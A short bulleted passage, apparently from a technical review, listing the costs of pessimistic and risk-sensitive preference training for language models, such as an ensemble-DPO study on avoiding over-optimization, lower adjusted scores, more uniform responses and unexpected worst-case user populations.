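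- *More caution lowers overall quality without making training more stable.* Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several policies on separate parts of the data and favor responses that all of them consider likely. With ordinary DPO, win rates rose at first and then dropped. Two or three policies were enough to prevent the drop, but on two of the models, adding more policies made the results worse because each one learned from less data. Barla and colleagues recommend the smallest number that makes the estimates reliably pessimistic.
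- *A response's adjusted score is lower than every reward model's estimate.*
- *Responses to the same prompt become nearly identical.* In the risk-sensitive experiments, the quality of repeated responses varied 3 to 5 times less than for the untrained model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* counts this as an advantage, and for safety advice it probably is, but for creative writing it could be a loss.
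- *The worst case that determines the policy is one nobody expects*, such as a population in which every user writes in Chinese.
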